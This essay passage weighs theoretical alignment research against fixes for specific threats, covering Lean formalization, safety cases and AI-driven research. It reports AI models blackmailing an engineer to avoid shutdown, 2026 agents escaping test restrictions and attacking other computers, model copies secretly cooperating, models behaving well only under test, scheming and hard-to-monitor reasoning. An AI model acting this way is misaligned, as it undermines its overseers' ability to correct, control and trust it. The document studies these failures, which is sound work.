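Clark (October 2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that Resolution had used AI agents to write Hironaka's theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A researcher first worked with agents on a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into small steps. One agent then directed others, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. This took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computation, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

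Hironaka's theorem was not in doubt, so the result adds nothing new about neural networks. It is useful because agents can now build on the theorem and have a computer check their work. Resolution's researchers said in a passage Clark quoted that they had already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. They hope eventually to shape how models learn. Making proofs easier to produce helps less with choosing the right definitions, which the founders suspect is the hardest part of mathematics.

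Resolution has the money to try. It has a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, so the sizes of the grants are not a direct comparison of the two kinds of theory. But the larger grant does show that the funder's earlier doubts were not about theory as such.

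### What developers have used

Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, a group that includes ARC and Timaeus, had yet affected how deep learning works in the largest and most capable models. They were arguing for a large new organization, so they had a reason to stress the shortfall, but several of them had worked at Timaeus and were also judging their own record. They described singular learning theory as a possible source of "knobs", such as the best moments to intervene in training, but not of guidance on how to set them.

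AI companies use some of what researchers have learned about neural networks. Developers plan training runs with scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Researchers found these laws by measurement, and UK AISI still lists why they hold as an open question. The laws are a success for the science of deep learning, though they have mainly helped developers build more capable models. Beam's use of an equation for how behaviors spread also shows that people who train models will use theory that predicts the effects of training. Companies may use more theory internally than they publish.

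By this standard, the criticism of agent foundations still applies to ARC and Timaeus. As Dewey put it in 2017, nobody had used the theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. ARC's estimators can predict the behavior of particular networks, but only random ones that do nothing useful. Estimates of the learning coefficient track real changes in trained networks, but these networks are small. Neither method has fixed a problem in a system that people use.

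Starting from neural networks also doesn't remove the conceptual questions. ARC's researchers work without a definition of "mechanistic" or "structure". One of Winer's two main candidates for what a model should be aligned to is deference to the user's future self. He calls this corrigibility, a topic MIRI put on its agenda in 2014.

The clearest advantage of ARC's approach is that people can find out sooner whether it is failing. Anyone can compare an estimator with sampling on the same network. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within six to twelve months. MIRI took about three years to give up on its private program.

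## Whether understanding has to come before work on specific threats

ARC and MIRI start from different places, but both bet that people need a general theory before they can rely on a fix for any particular failure. That is a stronger claim than saying theory helps. A developer might welcome a theory of agents and still be right to work on deception, blackmail or sabotage one at a time, with whatever methods succeed. Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue is set in a world where that can't work, so it can't settle whether our world is like that. Other episodes in the history of technology support both views.

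### Steam engines and secret codes

People built useful steam engines long before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt made a much better one in the 1760s and 1770s. Sadi Carnot did not work out the limit on what any heat engine can do until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C give 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent, while Newcomen's engines managed about 1 percent. Engineers could use this limit to see how much they could still improve, but it came after a century of tinkering. Boilers also burst and killed people in that century, but each explosion was local, and survivors could examine the wreck and build a stronger boiler.

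The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, takes cryptography as its model. Encryption schemes were once improvised, then repeatedly broken and patched. RESI says this changed when researchers defined security and invented methods that meet the definition under explicit assumptions.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, wrote such a definition with Silvio Micali in 1982. In one common version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. Suppose officers send their general only "attack" or "wait", using a public-key scheme, in which anyone can encrypt but only the general can decrypt. If the scheme always encrypts the same message the same way, a spy can encrypt both words and see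 which one matches the officers' message. A secure public-key scheme therefore has to use randomness when encrypting. This follows in two lines from the definition, but someone patching individual ciphers could easily miss it.

Even in cryptography, people built systems before they had the definition. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA public-key system in 1977, and its plain form fails Goldwasser and Micali's test. RESI itself describes definitions and constructions as developing together. Proofs of security also cover only what the definition includes. The usual definitions left out timing, and in the 1990s Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing a device's calculations.

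AI resembles steam power if people can survive its failures and learn from them, but cryptography is the closer comparison if an opponent searches each fix for gaps, as a codebreaker does. A model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test would be such an opponent, and passing more tests would be little evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

### Whether failures stay small enough to learn from

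Chris Olah, an adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2016 and later a founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program, and P versus NP to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimizers and is now at Anthropic, uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

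In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue for working on specific threats. In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped restrictions during tests, and some attacked other organizations' computers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the public learned of this while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. They want people to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defenses against each, which is the opposite of a threat-agnostic program. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

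In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues predict that if people build superintelligent AI with anything like present understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Unlike after a burst boiler, nobody would be left to investigate what went wrong.

Both sides could be right, since many small failures might come before one that nobody survives. It would then matter whether the lessons from the small failures apply to the fatal one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely run experiments in those situations, so they have to get good behavior in safe ones and find some reason to expect it in dangerous ones.

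Failures may also become harder to notice. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on agents leaving visible traces, so these trends weaken it, though they don't show that a hidden catastrophe is likely.

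### Training away blackmail

The best test of the claim that understanding must come first is whether people can fix specific problems without a theory of agency. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in fictional situations where the models acted on their own with tools such as email. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behavior.

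They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and didn't give in, but this barely helped. The same kind of training worked much better when the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. The most efficient data was quite unlike the tests and consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

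| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3 |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 or less |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

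Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the cause was Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats. A model that suddenly had tools and a dramatic plot might fall back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. If so, it should misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it did. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, even though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. They didn't need a definition of an agent or a goal to do this work.

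But the direct remedy also failed as advocates of theory would expect. Training on situations like the tests reduced misbehavior in the tests but not in separate, broader audits. A developer who stopped there would have lost a warning sign without fixing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the advice data led to better results in the audits.

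Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their best methods work, and they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Seven months later Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible because researchers can find training that carries over to new situations by trial and error, even though they can't yet predict which training will.

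This is a real gap in understanding, though it may not be the one that agent foundations set out to fill. A theory of how trained networks generalize would help Anthropic more directly than a theory of ideal agents. Two well-funded teams that once hoped to understand networks completely also no longer think they should do so before they tackle particular failures. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts, and Lindsey reports that it now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey's reason is partly urgency, so the change doesn't prove that full understanding was a bad goal.

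### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair's *Agent foundations* defends the opposite choice. Altair wants to understand something real, the behavior of agents, by almost entirely mathematical means. This combines the aim of science, which tries to explain what people have observed, with the methods of mathematics, which is free to study structures that match nothing real. He thinks this is possible because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He says that once people had the right definition of computation, they could stop checking it against physical machines, and that they invented general-purpose programming languages before they had built general-purpose computers. They have also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the hardware.

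By his own account, though, researchers don't yet know which mathematical objects describe agency. Checking becomes unnecessary only after someone finds the right definition, so the comparison with computation applies to a stage the field hasn't reached.

One reader argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another reader answered that most experiments also lead nowhere, and listed ideas that began with thought alone, such as Einstein's on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. The first reader replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed. The first reader is right on this point, because although a good idea can come without an experiment, people came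 to rely on hardly any of the listed theories of the physical world without one.

A third reader compared the field to string theory, which also studies things that experiments can't reach. Altair replied that the reader had misunderstood him, because he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He doesn't have one yet, after a little over three years of work, and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. His aim of making predictions about current systems is hard to reconcile with his original post, where he wrote that experiments on existing models would be useless to him because those models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand.

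Another participant in the discussion did offer a test. He had used Solomonoff induction to predict that language models would be fairly good at continuing the output of random programs without extra training, and they apparently are, though he called the connection very loose. The belief-state experiments are a better example of abstract theory that held up when tested on neural networks, but their theory came from physics.

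Altair's most interesting precedent is nuclear physics. He notes that physicists got the first nuclear reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try, as people may have to do with very powerful AI. The history of that work supports a mixture of theory and experiment. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each free neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single neutron produces 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's group could therefore measure k in small, safe piles and calculate how large a pile would have to be for the reaction to sustain itself. They built many such piles before the first reactor ran in 1942.

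From their theory, they knew what to measure in a safe system to predict how a dangerous one would behave. Nobody has a comparable quantity for AI. If agent foundations produced one, that would justify the field better than any analogy, and its researchers would need experiments to test it.

### What a safety case has to define

Developers could also borrow from safety engineers, who don't wait for a complete theory either. Their main tool is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and researchers have begun to discuss how to write them for the most advanced AI.

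Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that this route leads back to the questions its users hoped to avoid. The first step in a safety case is to draw a system boundary around everything the designer is responsible for. A boundary that is too small leaves out some risks, and one that is too large makes the designer answer for risks that nobody on the team controls. Engineers then specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They usually consider only harm from intended use, not attacks.

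It isn't obvious where the boundary of an AI agent lies. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what "the agent" was in a 2026 incident in which copies of a model that were supposed to work separately shared what they had found. It might have been the model's weights, one running copy, that copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group. Each answer gives developers something different to test and fix. Examining one copy at a time would have missed the cooperation.

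The other two steps have similar problems. An agent that obtains internet access it wasn't supposed to have has changed its own operating conditions. If a model might be deceiving its developers, engineers can't leave attackers aside, because the attacker may be the system itself. Agent foundations researchers have worked on these problems, for example in Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and in subsystem alignment.

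A safety case raises these questions, but it may not need general answers to them. A company can draw a generous boundary around every copy it runs and every computer those copies can reach. This is clumsy, but Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of control would have prevented the most serious of the 2026 incidents. The approach weakens as agents spread across machines other people own.

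Researchers have also drafted safety cases without any general theory of agency. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system that learns by arguing against a copy of itself. The case rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The paper also lists open research problems that would have to be solved before the case was convincing. These problems are narrower than "what is an agent?", and a researcher can work on them one at a time.

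Developers may be far from a convincing safety case. According to the post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, even quite favorable evidence might leave a 3 percent chance that a model is scheming. To get the risk of an existential catastrophe down to 0.25 percent, developers would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it isn't. More tests of the same kind won't easily provide that, since a schemer would try to pass them.

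Writing safety cases may itself reduce confusion. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of their value to come from "improving the clarity of researchers' thinking". He learned from working on them, for example, to worry about problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Others fear that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will convince themselves that it is. If Clymer is right, people can become somewhat less confused by doing a practical task, which weakens the case that deconfusion has to come first.

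### When proofs become cheap

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations mainly because they thought it was too slow. They still think time is short, and in 2025 Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. On whether its own approach is fast enough, RESI says on its website, "It has to be", which states a need but gives no evidence. RESI also gives a better reason for pursuing the approach, which is that definitions and impossibility results can inform current systems along the way.

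AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Resolution's agents formalized a famous 1964 proof in Lean in about a week. If the difficulty of proving theorems was holding agent foundations back, the field should now move far faster.

The record suggests that slow proofs weren't what held this research back. Critics of logical induction and of the power-seeking theorems, including Turner, accepted the proofs but doubted their practical relevance. Faster proofs would not have changed the minds of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 either. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition of shutdown, but not that the definition matches what people mean by shutting a machine down.

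An example in Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* shows how much a result can depend on finding the right definitions. One person asks an AI assistant how to make a coworker unhappy. Another suspects that a coworker is trying to make her unhappy, and asks what strategies to expect. The same list of strategies would answer both questions. Conitzer and his coauthors proved that an assistant can't meet three conditions at once: helping well-intentioned people as much as possible, not giving ill-intentioned people the same full help, and giving advice that doesn't depend on who is asking. The basic reason was short once they had stated these conditions, and the hard part was noticing that they were the ones worth stating.

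Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people choose definitions, because a researcher learns what is wrong with a definition by seeing what follows from it. Soares and colleagues had to work out the consequences of the correction term before they discovered that a utility-indifferent agent might build helpers that ignore the off switch. An AI system could look for such a flaw in many candidate definitions overnight. RESI plans to use AI to stress-test definitions as well as to write and check proofs.

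The same tools could also produce thousands of correct theorems about the wrong objects. If most elegant mathematics has no use, as Altair's critic argued, producing more of it won't make the useful part easier to find. Agent foundations has few outside checks on relevance, so it is more exposed to this problem than a field where experiments can rule out bad ideas.

AI is speeding up targeted work too, probably by more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't optimized for. They beat the methods of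 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help.

Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works. They contrast these with tasks that a person has to judge, where the person may miss the AI's mistakes. Choosing a definition of agency or corrigibility is a task of the second kind. Soares and Fallenstein's old warning applies to it, because a system that might deceive people shouldn't decide what counts as deception. So people who can judge definitions become more valuable as the work around that judgment gets easier. This favors foundational research over work that agents can already do, provided that there is time for it and the researchers judge well.

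Very few people work on agent foundations. Altair hopes the field will have as many researchers as there once were nuclear physicists. The *Agent Foundations 2026* conference at Carnegie Mellon in March, which Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced for the research organization Iliad, was planned for about 35 people. The *Alignment Journal* gives the field a source of outside criticism that it lacked when Open Philanthropy had to recruit its own professors to review the work. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of each review. Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem is under review there.

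Reviewers can catch an assumption that doesn't fit, but they can't supply a concept nobody has thought of. Conitzer, one of the journal's advisers, still asks in his slides whether agents are a good way to think about AI in the abstract at all, and whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of superintelligence and today's language models. A proof assistant can't answer either question, and an experiment can help with the second only after someone has said which property of today's models is supposed to carry over.
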